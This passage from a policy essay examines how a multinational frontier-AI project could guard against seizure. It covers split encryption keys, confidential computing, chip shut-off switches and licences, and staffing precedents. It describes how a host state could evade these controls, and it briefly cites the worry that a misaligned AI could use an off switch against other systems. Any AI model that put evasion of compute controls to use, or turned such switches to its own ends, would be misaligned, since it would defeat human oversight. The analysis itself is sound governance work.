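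The buildings would be worth much more to China. A 20-point site would triple its compute and save it 16 months, which is a good reason for Washington to resist equal shares. Copied weights would save China even more time, nearly 24 months, but with fewer chips it could run only about a seventh as many copies of the model as the United States. The United States would therefore still have an advantage if both states stole the weights on the same day.

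### Training one model in several countries

Developers normally train a model in one data centre because the machines exchange data constantly. After each batch of training data, the machines calculate corrections to the weights, combine them, and apply the result before starting on the next batch. If the machines were far apart, their chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, greatly reduces the traffic. Each site starts with a copy of the same model and trains it alone for H steps. It then sends out only the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it ended with. If there are M sites, the shared correction is

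Δ = (1/M) × (sum over all sites of starting weights − final weights)

A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues from the new version. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step.

Splitting a training run across sites adds only trivially to the compute needed, unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). This estimate comes from a simulator because nobody has published the overhead at frontier scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that matched single-site quality after training across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. The run needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, but it was far smaller than a frontier run, and all four regions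 were in one country.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000-kilometre fibre link and found that updates could be cut from 16 bits per value to 5 with almost no harm. Missing 2% of the exchanges also made little difference. But when long outages made sites miss between a fifth and a quarter of the exchanges, the model's final error rose by about 16%, so a host that repeatedly cut off its site could do real damage. The simulation used a toy model with 22,000 parameters, so the results may not hold for large models.

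Splitting a very large training run may even help, because in conventional training one broken chip can stall everything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method in which a central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 40% of its time on useful work when run as a single unit, 73% when divided into four groups, and 86% when divided into sixteen. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

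Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The argument that training has to happen in one place is therefore outdated, and American officials would need another reason to reject a site abroad.

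The political drawback is larger, because these methods put a full copy of the model at every site. Moving from one host to nine makes each building less valuable to seize, but it gives nine governments the chance to copy the weights. Splitting the model so that no site held all of it would require the constant traffic between sites that DiLoCo avoids.

The merging program can also be set to wait for at least K of the M sites before it updates the model. With one American and one Chinese site and K = 1, either could carry on after the other left, so the work would survive the seizure of one site. With K = 2, either could stop the shared run by disconnecting. A rival would want K = 2, and would also want to know which country the merging program ran in. Even with K = 2, the country hosting the program could take the latest copy of the model and continue training alone.

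### Neutral soil and digital embassies

Putting the data centres in a neutral country looks like an obvious compromise, and digital embassies offer a legal model for it. A digital embassy is a data facility in one country that operates under another's authority. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backups of government records in a digital embassy in Luxembourg. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a global framework for such arrangements and calls them a credible way to extend a state's AI infrastructure beyond its borders, provided governments run them well.

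Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg holds backup copies of government data. If Luxembourg seized them, Estonia would face a privacy scandal but still have the originals. An AI project's main site would hold the original model and the machines that run it, so the host could seize both. It is also unclear which country's embassy a joint project's site would be. One answer is to give each of two great powers its own hall in the same neutral country, with its own chips and guards. Each would have half the compute but no army nearby, so it would have less chance of seizing the other's half than if the site were on its own soil.

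Land and water needs rule out many hosts. A single AI training facility may need at least 200 acres, and the largest can draw up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the World Economic Forum. Electricity is a harder limit. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt training run would use more power than all of Switzerland, which averages around 6.5 gigawatts. The Gulf states have the power and land, and in May 2025 Washington announced plans with the United Arab Emirates for a five-gigawatt campus. But Egan wants safeguards there to ensure that Gulf states never overtake the United States in compute, which suggests that Washington may not treat them as neutral.

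A small host country can keep out burglars, refuse an improper request from a foreign police force, and make pressure public. Its border also helps. An American president could send federal agents to a data centre in Virginia within hours, but would have to invade Switzerland to do the same there, and nobody could mistake an invasion for a regulatory dispute. The advisers in 1946 wanted this sort of warning.

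A small host could not stop an invasion. The great powers of Europe guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by treaty in 1839, but Germany invaded it in 1914. A small host could also do little about sanctions, threats to its banks or a foreign intelligence service working through the company that runs the site. The host might itself be tempted to take control of the compute, since 40 points would give it four times as much as China has. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host can press for concessions in later disputes because moving a data centre is so expensive.

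A rival might reasonably accept a site in a neutral country as protection against a sudden seizure of the data centres, but it should not rely on the location to protect the model weights.

### Within reach of attack

On 1 March 2026, Iran responded to an American military operation with drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings concludes that an agreement with a host state can't guarantee a data centre's physical safety, and that reinforced buildings and air defences may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

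Some of this vulnerability could reassure a rival. If the rival can destroy the data centre after a seizure, the seizing state gains less and the rival loses less. Suppose this cuts the loss from capture, L in the acceptance test, from 90 to 50. The rival will then tolerate a 0.25 chance of capture, up from 0.15. A project that wanted this effect would avoid bunkers and put its sites far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

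But the rival could use the same missiles before any seizure, so, like other means of sabotage, they raise A, the value of the rival's best alternative. If A rises from −5 to 0, the tolerable chance drops back to about 0.17. If A reaches 5, the tolerable chance drops to about 0.08, and the rival is harder to win over than it was at the start. Vulnerability to missiles helps only when a strike is much more useful to the rival after a seizure than before one.

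A strike would also do little good if the host had already copied the weights to other data centres, of which the United States has many. The rival would therefore have to strike early, perhaps on an ambiguous sign such as a site going offline for repairs, and a false alarm could start a war. Other countries could also attack for reasons unrelated to the project, as Iran did when it struck a commercial cloud company. Members with staff in the building would want air defences, but these would make it harder for a rival to undo a seizure.

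### Whose chips

Even a balanced set of sites would depend on a few companies for chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60% of the AI compute now in use, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to report their location, and it claimed that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had other motives for discouraging purchases, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

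The suspicion was still hard to dismiss. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that its maker regularly updates. Nvidia could show Chinese engineers a great deal without proving that nothing was hidden, and a later update could add a new function. The bill in Congress also made the fear more plausible, because a location check is a small, openly proposed version of what the regulator said it feared.

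Washington can control equipment without a hidden device by refusing to license replacements. In January 2025 it announced caps on chip exports to most countries, including Switzerland. It later withdrew the rule, but Egan writes that the rule had clearly signalled that the United States was willing and able to control access to compute. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes President Trump as saying in late 2025 that "we will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips except the United States. His government soon allowed sales of an older model, the H200. A rival would notice that US policy can tighten or loosen quickly.

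Americans distrust Chinese equipment at least as much. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If a joint project installed these chips, its American engineers might need a licence to work on it.

Each power could fill its own site with chips it trusts. This has become technically easier because newer training methods let sites work at different speeds and exchange only updates to the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists mixed generations of hardware among the advantages of one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo. Supply is the bigger difficulty. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. China would need roughly 42 times that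 capacity to equip a 20-point site.

Until Chinese production grows enormously, China's half of an equal project would have to run mostly on American-designed chips. To reassure China, the members could buy chips well ahead of need, store spares on site and let Chinese engineers take apart chips chosen at random from each delivery. They could also install only software updates that both sides had examined. These precautions would make a widespread hardware backdoor riskier to plant and would give China some time if the United States stopped deliveries. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a stockpile that seemed generous at the founding would be badly out of date two years later.

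## Shared keys and shut-off switches

An army that occupies a data centre gains much less if it can't unlock the model stored there or keep the chips running. A project could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among several governments, and give governments elsewhere a switch that shuts down the chips. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposes both measures.

### Splitting a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only somebody with the key, a long random number, can read it. Governments can share a key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The mathematics enforces a threshold, so that any k of n holders can recover the key and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Cutting the key into pieces and giving one to each government would be less secure, because every holder would know part of the key, and less reliable, because losing one piece would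 make the file unreadable.

Suppose three governments share the secret number 7, and any two of them should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the secret as the starting height of a line:

y = 7 + 3x

The governments receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so the first two governments can work out that the slope is 13 − 10 = 3 and the starting height is 10 − 3 = 7. A government acting alone has only one point, and lines of every slope pass through it.

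This simple version leaks some information about the secret. If everyone knows that the slope is a positive whole number, the holder of the share 10 can tell that the secret is below 10. Real systems avoid this with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock numbered from 0 to 16, the three shares stay the same, but all 17 possible secrets fit a share of 10 equally well. Real keys need a much bigger clock, and a six-of-nine rule needs a curve that takes six points to determine.

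Whoever prepares the shares sees the secret, which would be a problem if an American official did it. To avoid this, each government can draw its own line, hand out points on it and add up the points it receives. The secret is then the sum of all the starting heights, and nobody ever sees it whole. The governments can also replace the shares regularly, in case a spy steals them one at a time. If the line becomes y = 7 + 5x, the secret is still 7 but the shares are 12, 17 and 22. A spy who combined the first government's old share, 10, with the second government's new one, 17, would calculate 3 instead of 7.

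### Who could unlock the model

Under the plan in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. A footnote suggests using Shamir's method. The United States would need at least five allies to unlock the weights, while any six allies could do so without its consent. Of the 130 possible coalitions of six or more founders, 37 exclude the United States.

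China holds no share, so none of the 130 coalitions needs its consent. Its protection would depend on at least four founders refusing, much as in a vote on releasing the weights.

Giving China one share as a tenth holder would hardly help, because the original nine could still reach six without it. China would need enough shares to stop everyone else from reaching the threshold. For example, the project could issue 13 shares, give China four and each founder one, and require ten to unlock the model. The nine founders would then need China's agreement, and China would need the agreement of any six founders. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a similar rule for approving changes to the software on AI chips. They expect major states to insist on a block of their own, since other states could otherwise combine against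 them.

A block of this kind also lets China make the weights permanently unreadable by destroying its shares. The members might accept that risk for an old model they could retrain, but probably not for one that cost a trillion dollars.

Splitting the key also does nothing about copies that already exist. The company that trained the model had the weights in readable form, and it can't prove that it deleted every copy.

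### A running model has to be readable somewhere

The key protects the model's weights only while they are stored on a disk. To answer a question, the machine has to decrypt the weights into its memory so that the chips can calculate with them. During training, the weights stay there for months and change at every step. Six founders who combine their shares of the key are therefore approving the model's start, but not each later use. Once the model is running, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it.

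Confidential computing is the main attempt to close this gap. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that the machine's owner never has. It can also provide attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded, which the founders could check before releasing the key. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips protects the weights in the chips' memory, on the connection to the main processor, and on the links between AI chips in the same system.

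The technology is improving fast. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said its central limitation was the lack of support for jobs using several AI chips, and that it needed more research before governments could rely on it. Security specialists have begun to write the technology into their requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would have AI chips check one another's identity before exchanging data, without trusting the machines that host them.

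A host state is a much more capable attacker than these systems were built to resist. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's earlier system, the system's protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access to a machine have already defeated protections of this general type, and it treats machines in tightly guarded data centres as safer for that reason. A rival cannot rely on that safeguard if the host state supplies the guards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by the best-resourced states is 18 months to four years away.

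The rival would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because an attestation depends on a chain of signatures that ends with that company. If an American site used Nvidia chips, Beijing would be relying on an American company to vouch for what happened there. If Washington compelled the company to help, somebody could copy the weights while the attestation still looked normal. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei chips in Shanghai. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the hardware vendor controls the keys in such systems by default, and that secure modules for model weights may need a different arrangement.

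### Chips with rules built in

A more ambitious idea would put the chip's security under several governments' control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors the chip's use and can enforce rules about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tries to break in. The second processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed them.

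Two hostile blocs would still have to trust the device, and Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to manage this:

- The blocs could design it together in the open and make each other justify every choice, so that a hidden weakness would be hard to slip in.
- Each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor, with the device locking if the two disagreed.
- Each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other to be unable to break out.

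They would not use the last method for the monitoring processor, because one bloc could build in a flaw and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Inspectors would then test a random sample of finished devices. At Aarne and Petrie's suggested rate of one in a thousand, a state that slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply would have a 63% chance of being caught. That is a reasonable deterrent against secret training, which takes many chips. But the same hardware could still fail to protect a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including.

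Nobody has deployed such devices at the frontier. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer started work. Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might be able to detach it more easily. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system intended to work without a jointly trusted chip. It uses optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre, to let people observe equipment they don't trust. Such a system might record a large file leaving over the network, but it wouldn't stop the file or detect somebody reading the memory directly.

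For now, a rival with a blocking share can trust a split key a good deal while the weights are in storage, but it should have much less trust in any technical protection for a model running on the host's territory.

### Centrifuges that would wreck themselves

The idea of making a seized plant useless is older than AI. By 2006 Iran was experimenting with uranium enrichment, and Western governments wanted it to stop. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to make reactor fuel, but a government can modify them to make bomb material. In *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, Thomson and Forden (2006) proposed that Iran and Western governments jointly own and run a plant in Iran. Thomson had headed policy planning at the British Foreign Office, and Forden had worked for the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq.

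The Forward's *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation* sets out the details of a multilateral partnership to enrich uranium in Iran. Iran would lease its existing equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else. The partnership would install about 50,000 centrifuges from Urenco, a European consortium, in batches over seven years or more. Most workers on every shift would be foreigners. The plant would rely on black-box operation, in which a state hosts equipment but has no access to the technology inside it. Only citizens of Urenco's member countries would handle the sensitive parts of Urenco's machines. Iran would get the same protection for its own older centrifuges, which only Iranians would handle.

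The Urenco centrifuges would also contain self-destruct mechanisms. Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, quotes the two men's explanation from a defence magazine. Operators normally keep the rotors spinning constantly because they are hard to bring back up to speed. The designers might be able to make a rotor's bearing break, or the whole rotor smash into its casing, if someone stopped the rotor to convert the plant. Iran would then need many years of development before it could use the machines. Supplying Iran with advanced centrifuges, about 50 times as powerful as its own, was one of the most controversial parts of the plan, but it would have made the damage harder to repair.

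Thomson and Forden accepted that Iran could still seize the plant, writing that expropriation "is feasible, and cannot be dismissed". They also relied on the threat of retaliation by the governments whose property Iran would have taken, to which Iran would have been vulnerable until it had built and tested a weapon. Nobody ever built the plant or its self-destruct mechanism.

It was clever because stopping the rotors would have wrecked them, so no foreign government would have had to notice the seizure, agree on a response and send a signal. But a long power cut might have wrecked them too.

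AI offers nothing quite like the bearing. A government that wants to use a research model for war planning doesn't have to stop or rebuild anything, since its officials can type different questions. The closest equivalent is an enclosure that disables a chip when someone opens it, which would hinder a host that wanted to alter the machines but not one that used them as they were. Destroying the chips would also be less final than wrecking a centrifuge to stop it making bomb material, because a copy of the weights will run on other chips.

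### Switches for the project's data centres

Forethought wants shut-off switches for the data centres in case the United States takes full control of them after creating AGI. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the switches, but China's leader would not. The plan does not specify whether one leader could shut the data centres down alone.

Forethought admits that Washington might refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the United States would own 52 of every 67 chips, or more than three-quarters. By destroying all of their own chips, the other eight founders would deprive the United States of some computing power, but they couldn't stop it from running the model.

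A switch can work in two ways. With a command switch, the chips run until they receive a message to stop, so a host can defeat it by cutting the cable that carries the message. With an operating licence, the chips run only until a fixed date unless the agreed governments sign a renewal. If the host cuts the cable, the renewal never arrives and the chips stop on that date. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update, a change to the basic software on the chip, might add such a licence to existing hardware if the manufacturers cooperated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing licences now, alongside the more elaborate enclosures.

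If each licence lasted three months, a host that seized the site the day after a renewal could run the model there for almost three months. A weekly licence would cut that to a few days, but a software fault or diplomatic quarrel that blocked a renewal could stop the whole project within a week.

In the acceptance test, a working licence would reduce the rival's loss from capture, as the threat of a missile strike does. Unlike missiles, it wouldn't also improve the rival's position outside the project, because the rival would get the switch only by joining. The licence wouldn't reduce the loss if the host had already copied the weights to its own data centres, which the switch wouldn't reach.

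### False alarms and blackmail

Every additional person who can stop the project is another person who might do so by mistake, out of spite or because someone had hacked the system. Suppose each of nine holders has a 2% chance of misusing the switch in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If any one holder can act alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.17

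or about 17% a year. Over five years it rises to about 60%. If two holders have to act, the yearly chance falls to about 1.3%, even if two separate misuses at any time in the same year count as a shutdown.

The two-holder rule looks far better, but if China became a tenth holder, it would need an American ally's help to use the switch against an American seizure. A different rule could let China use the switch alone but require two of the founders to act together.

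| Who can stop the machines | Chance of wrongful shutdown per year | Can China act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine founders | 17% | No |
| Any two of the nine founders | 1.3% | No |
| Any two of ten, including China | 1.6% | No |
| China alone, or any two founders | 3.3% | Yes |

On these figures, giving China its own switch adds about two percentage points to the yearly risk, which seems worth accepting to make the project credible to China. American negotiators would dispute the assumed 2% chance that China would misuse the switch. If they put it at 10%, the risk in the last row would rise to about 11%. The holders' mistakes also might not be independent. A false report that soldiers had entered a site could convince several governments at once, and the two-holder figures would then be too low.

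The damage also depends on what the switch does. A pause loses some days of work, while destroying the chips could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. As with votes, it would make sense to let a rival pause the machines on its own but require more key holders to agree to anything permanent. A pause is still risky because it gives the host time to work on the chips while they are idle.

A holder could also threaten to let everyone's licences expire unless it got its way. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly frees its own chips from the system and then refuses to sign renewals for anybody else. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing licence when the holders can't agree on a new one. That would prevent blackmail, but if most of the holders were American allies, it would also let them keep a seized American site running over China's objections.

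Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes building switches into chips, calling them a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because buyers in China already suspect its chips of hiding such a switch. Its main objection is to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas a project's members would have openly agreed to theirs. But hacking would still be a risk, since anyone who learned to forge the shut-off signal could stop the most important computers in the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building an international "Off Switch", lists among its open questions how to prevent a misaligned AI from using the switch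 against other systems.

### Could the host disable the switch first?

The host chooses when to seize the project, so it can prepare. It could copy the weights, secretly disable the switches on some of the chips, wait for a new licence to arrive and then send in the police. When the rival used its switch, most of the site might shut down but the host could still have as many working chips as it needed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may have strong military and economic reasons to tamper with such controls. It concludes that regulators will need strong evidence that the controls are hard to defeat before trusting them.

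Tracking the chips would give only part of that evidence. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built optional software to show which country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that US congressman Bill Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the tracking in a proposed chip security law. Tracking could reveal that a host had moved chips to a secret site, but not that it had taken over the building and left every chip in place.

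A rival would want to test the switch, and the best way to do so is to destroy some of the chips. Its engineers could pick chips at random from the racks, try to open them and check whether they shut down for good. If the host had disabled the switches on 1% of the chips, testing 299 would find at least one of them 95% of the time. But 1% of a million-chip site is 10,000 chips, enough to run many copies of a model. If the host had altered only 0.1%, the engineers would have to test about 3,000 chips for the same chance of finding one, and a project of this size could bear that loss.

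Destroying samples would show that the enclosures worked on the day of the test, but not that a licence would expire when it should. The rival could test expiry with drills, withholding the renewal for one randomly chosen hall without warning and checking that its electricity use fell. A drill would disrupt training less if the project used newer methods that carry on when a group of machines drops out. The host could still tamper with the chips the following week, so the drills would have to continue for the life of the project. The rival would also need its own engineers inside the building to choose the chips and read the meters, and the host could refuse to let them in.

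## Staff, nationality and security clearances

A rival can test its shut-off switch only if engineers it trusts are inside the building, and it will trust its own nationals first. The other members will fear that those engineers are there to copy what they see.

The acceptance test gives some support to both sides. Engineers from the rival could spot an attempt at capture early, which lowers q, the chance of capture. They would also learn how to build the model, so if another state did capture the project, the rival could rebuild some of it at home. That lowers L, the rival's loss from capture. But the engineers could also take that knowledge home and rebuild the model even if nobody had captured the project. Guards and network monitors can make it hard to carry out the model weights, but they can't stop someone from leaving with a training method they remember.

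Specialists on Iran's nuclear programme have disagreed about how much protection foreign staff provide. Thomson, who proposed the shared enrichment plant in Iran, thought they would make secret work and expropriation harder. In the Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew and Patrick Clawson argue that foreign workers would not remove the danger of seizure, and that Iran could take even American inspectors hostage. They are probably right that foreign staff could not stop soldiers from seizing a site. But a host that wanted to copy model weights secretly would have to hide it from the staff, and secret copying is the greater danger for an AI project.

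### What a clearance certifies

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. Investigators usually check criminal records, debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and repeat the checks every few years. A NATO agreement printed in Tractatenblad (1998), the Dutch treaty series, requires them to consider the person's loyalty and trustworthiness. To see a particular secret, a cleared person must also have a "need to know". The *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), an agreement between the Dutch government and the United States, defines this as a decision by someone who already holds the information that the person requires it for an official task.

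Clearances are national because governments hold the police files and intelligence reports used in vetting, and only a government can prosecute someone who betrays a secret. Allies therefore rely on each other's vetting. When Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands prepared to share centrifuge technology, they agreed to admit visitors to restricted areas only if the visitors' own state had cleared them (Tractatenblad's *Interim Agreement* (1970)). This reliance can fail badly even between close allies. The United States let the physicist Klaus Fuchs work on its wartime atomic bomb after Britain assured it that he had been vetted, and he passed the design to the Soviet Union.

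An alliance's clearances do little to reassure a state outside it. NATO's agreement on atomic information, in Tractatenblad (2020), restricts access to cleared nationals of member states. An earlier Tractatenblad text gives the full test for clearance, which is whether clearing the person would endanger the security of NATO or of the member state. To Beijing, a clearance looks like official confirmation that the holder will take NATO's side. An engineer who would refuse to help the United States against China might well be denied one. Washington would view a Chinese clearance the same way.

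### "No neutral men"

Perhaps the staff could stop serving their own countries altogether. Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, defended this idea in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He was answering the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had reportedly told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Time reported that Khrushchev accused Hammarskjöld of favouring the West in the Congo crisis and wanted three secretaries to run the UN's staff instead of one. The three would have represented the West, the Communist states and the neutral countries.

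The idea of national secretaries predates Khrushchev. The first plan for the League of Nations had nine, each with a national staff. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead created a single international staff whose members could not take instructions from any government. The UN copied this rule. In 1945 most of its members also rejected a proposal to require governments' consent before the UN hired their nationals.

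Hammarskjöld conceded that officials have sympathies and ideals, but said that they, like judges, can notice their sympathies and keep them out of their decisions. When their instructions don't settle a question, officials can look to the Charter, international law, and advisory committees of governments with opposing views.

This answer works well for a project's director, whose decisions are mostly visible and can be compared with the charter. It does much less to settle fears about spies, because a spy's visible work may be neutral. Khrushchev's remedy has a different defect, because three directors who each answered to a bloc would have every reason to be as partisan as he believed officials to be.

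### Loyalty checks on Americans at the UN

The United States had already strained the UN's independence. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities held highly publicised investigations into the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff. President Truman's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) then set up permanent checks on every American the UN employed or was considering hiring. If a search of government files found anything damaging, the FBI investigated fully. A board then advised whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the United States government.

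The Secretary-General kept the final decision. Hammarskjöld recalled that the UN accepted information from governments but would not dismiss anyone on a government's suspicion alone, or on evidence the government refused to disclose. Dismissing someone on those grounds would have amounted to taking instructions from a government.

The checks could influence people even if nobody was dismissed. David Ozonoff, a public health expert, went through a full FBI investigation in 1970 for a six-month job at the World Health Organization. When he wanted to work there again, he sued to avoid a second investigation. In *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak*, Judge Breyer (1984) held for a federal appeals court that applying the order to such applicants violated their right to free speech, because someone hoping for a job might avoid political groups that seemed to be disfavoured under the order. The organisation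 apparently had no similar agreement with any other country.

A rival would notice that these checks favoured Americans whom their government considered loyal. The checks would probably be much stricter in an AI project. Breyer found the security concerns in Ozonoff's case too slight to justify the order, but few judges would say the same about the secrets of a frontier model.

### American spies among the inspectors

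UNSCOM, the UN Special Commission, inspected Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Governments lent it almost all of its inspectors and headquarters staff, and paid them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM.

American intelligence services took advantage of this, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could intercept Iraqi military communications. Neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swede who led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler, knew about it, but Gellman's sources said the CIA told their American deputy. American officials had considered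 the risk that the operation would discredit international arms control, but thought the intelligence was valuable and discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but wouldn't comment on whether UNSCOM had known (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

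The affair suggests that a rival should care less about the number of foreign staff than about who maintains the equipment. It also illustrates a weakness of secondment, in which governments lend staff to a project, because a government can recall the people who ask awkward questions. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's chief engineer, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel, though not necessarily because of these clashes.

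A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). According to the British Iraq Inquiry, it also wanted the relationship with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", so that inspectors could receive information but would not supply it. UNMOVIC, the replacement inspectorate, put its staff on UN contracts and did not have to tell the British government when it hired Britons, a minister explained in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. Its team of 270 came from 44 countries and included 27 Americans, according to the Mail & Guardian. UNMOVIC concluded in its review that, with such a mixture of nationalities, Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda.

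These reforms made expertise harder to get. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts, especially in the early years. Few people had experience making biological or chemical weapons, and most of them came from a handful of states. According to a Washington Institute analysis, some Security Council members hoping to placate Iraq were pressing UNMOVIC to leave out experienced arms control specialists. An AI project that limited Americans to a tenth of its staff would have a similar problem. Hiring engineers on UN contracts also wouldn't rule out their having a second, secret employer.

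### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Members of a multinational AI project would fear that another member might not enforce the shared security rules, as happened in the best-known theft from a multinational project. In 1972 FDO, a Dutch subcontractor in the Urenco partnership, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The three partner governments' rules required a joint committee's express agreement before nationals of any other country could see confidential information. Nobody asked the committee about Khan, the minister Norman Lamont told the British Parliament (Hansard 1979). The Dutch also failed to report Khan's departure for Pakistan in 1975, and reported the apparent breach only long afterwards.

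*Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021) summarises a British government file that describes how easily Khan got information about centrifuges. He spent 16 days translating papers on the German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped with the translation, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The file contains conflicting statements about what his clearance allowed him to see. After returning to Pakistan, he and his intermediaries kept asking former colleagues for more.

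Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme and supplied centrifuge designs to Iran and Libya. A Dutch court convicted him, but another overturned the verdict (Los Angeles Times, *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

British officials saw no reason to think that A. Q. Khan was collecting secrets for Pakistan before 1975. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have prompted him to start. If so, even a thorough check in 1972 would have found nothing. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise prompt an engineer who joined an AI project in good faith to start spying.

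Lamont told Parliament that the shared rules were adequate if the partners applied them thoroughly. But each country enforced them on its own territory, so the government that had made the mistake also decided when to tell the others. An AI project could require that all members be told of every suspected breach within a day or so. It would have to apply the same rule to subcontractors, including the companies that repair chips and maintain the cooling systems.

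Pakistan also needed years to make use of what Khan took. It had to buy 6,200 steel tubes and other parts abroad, which gave foreign governments a chance to notice. A state that received copied weights and already had enough chips would not need to make any such purchases that other governments could notice.

### Ways to staff the project

The usual staffing arrangements tend to ease one side's fear at the other's expense.

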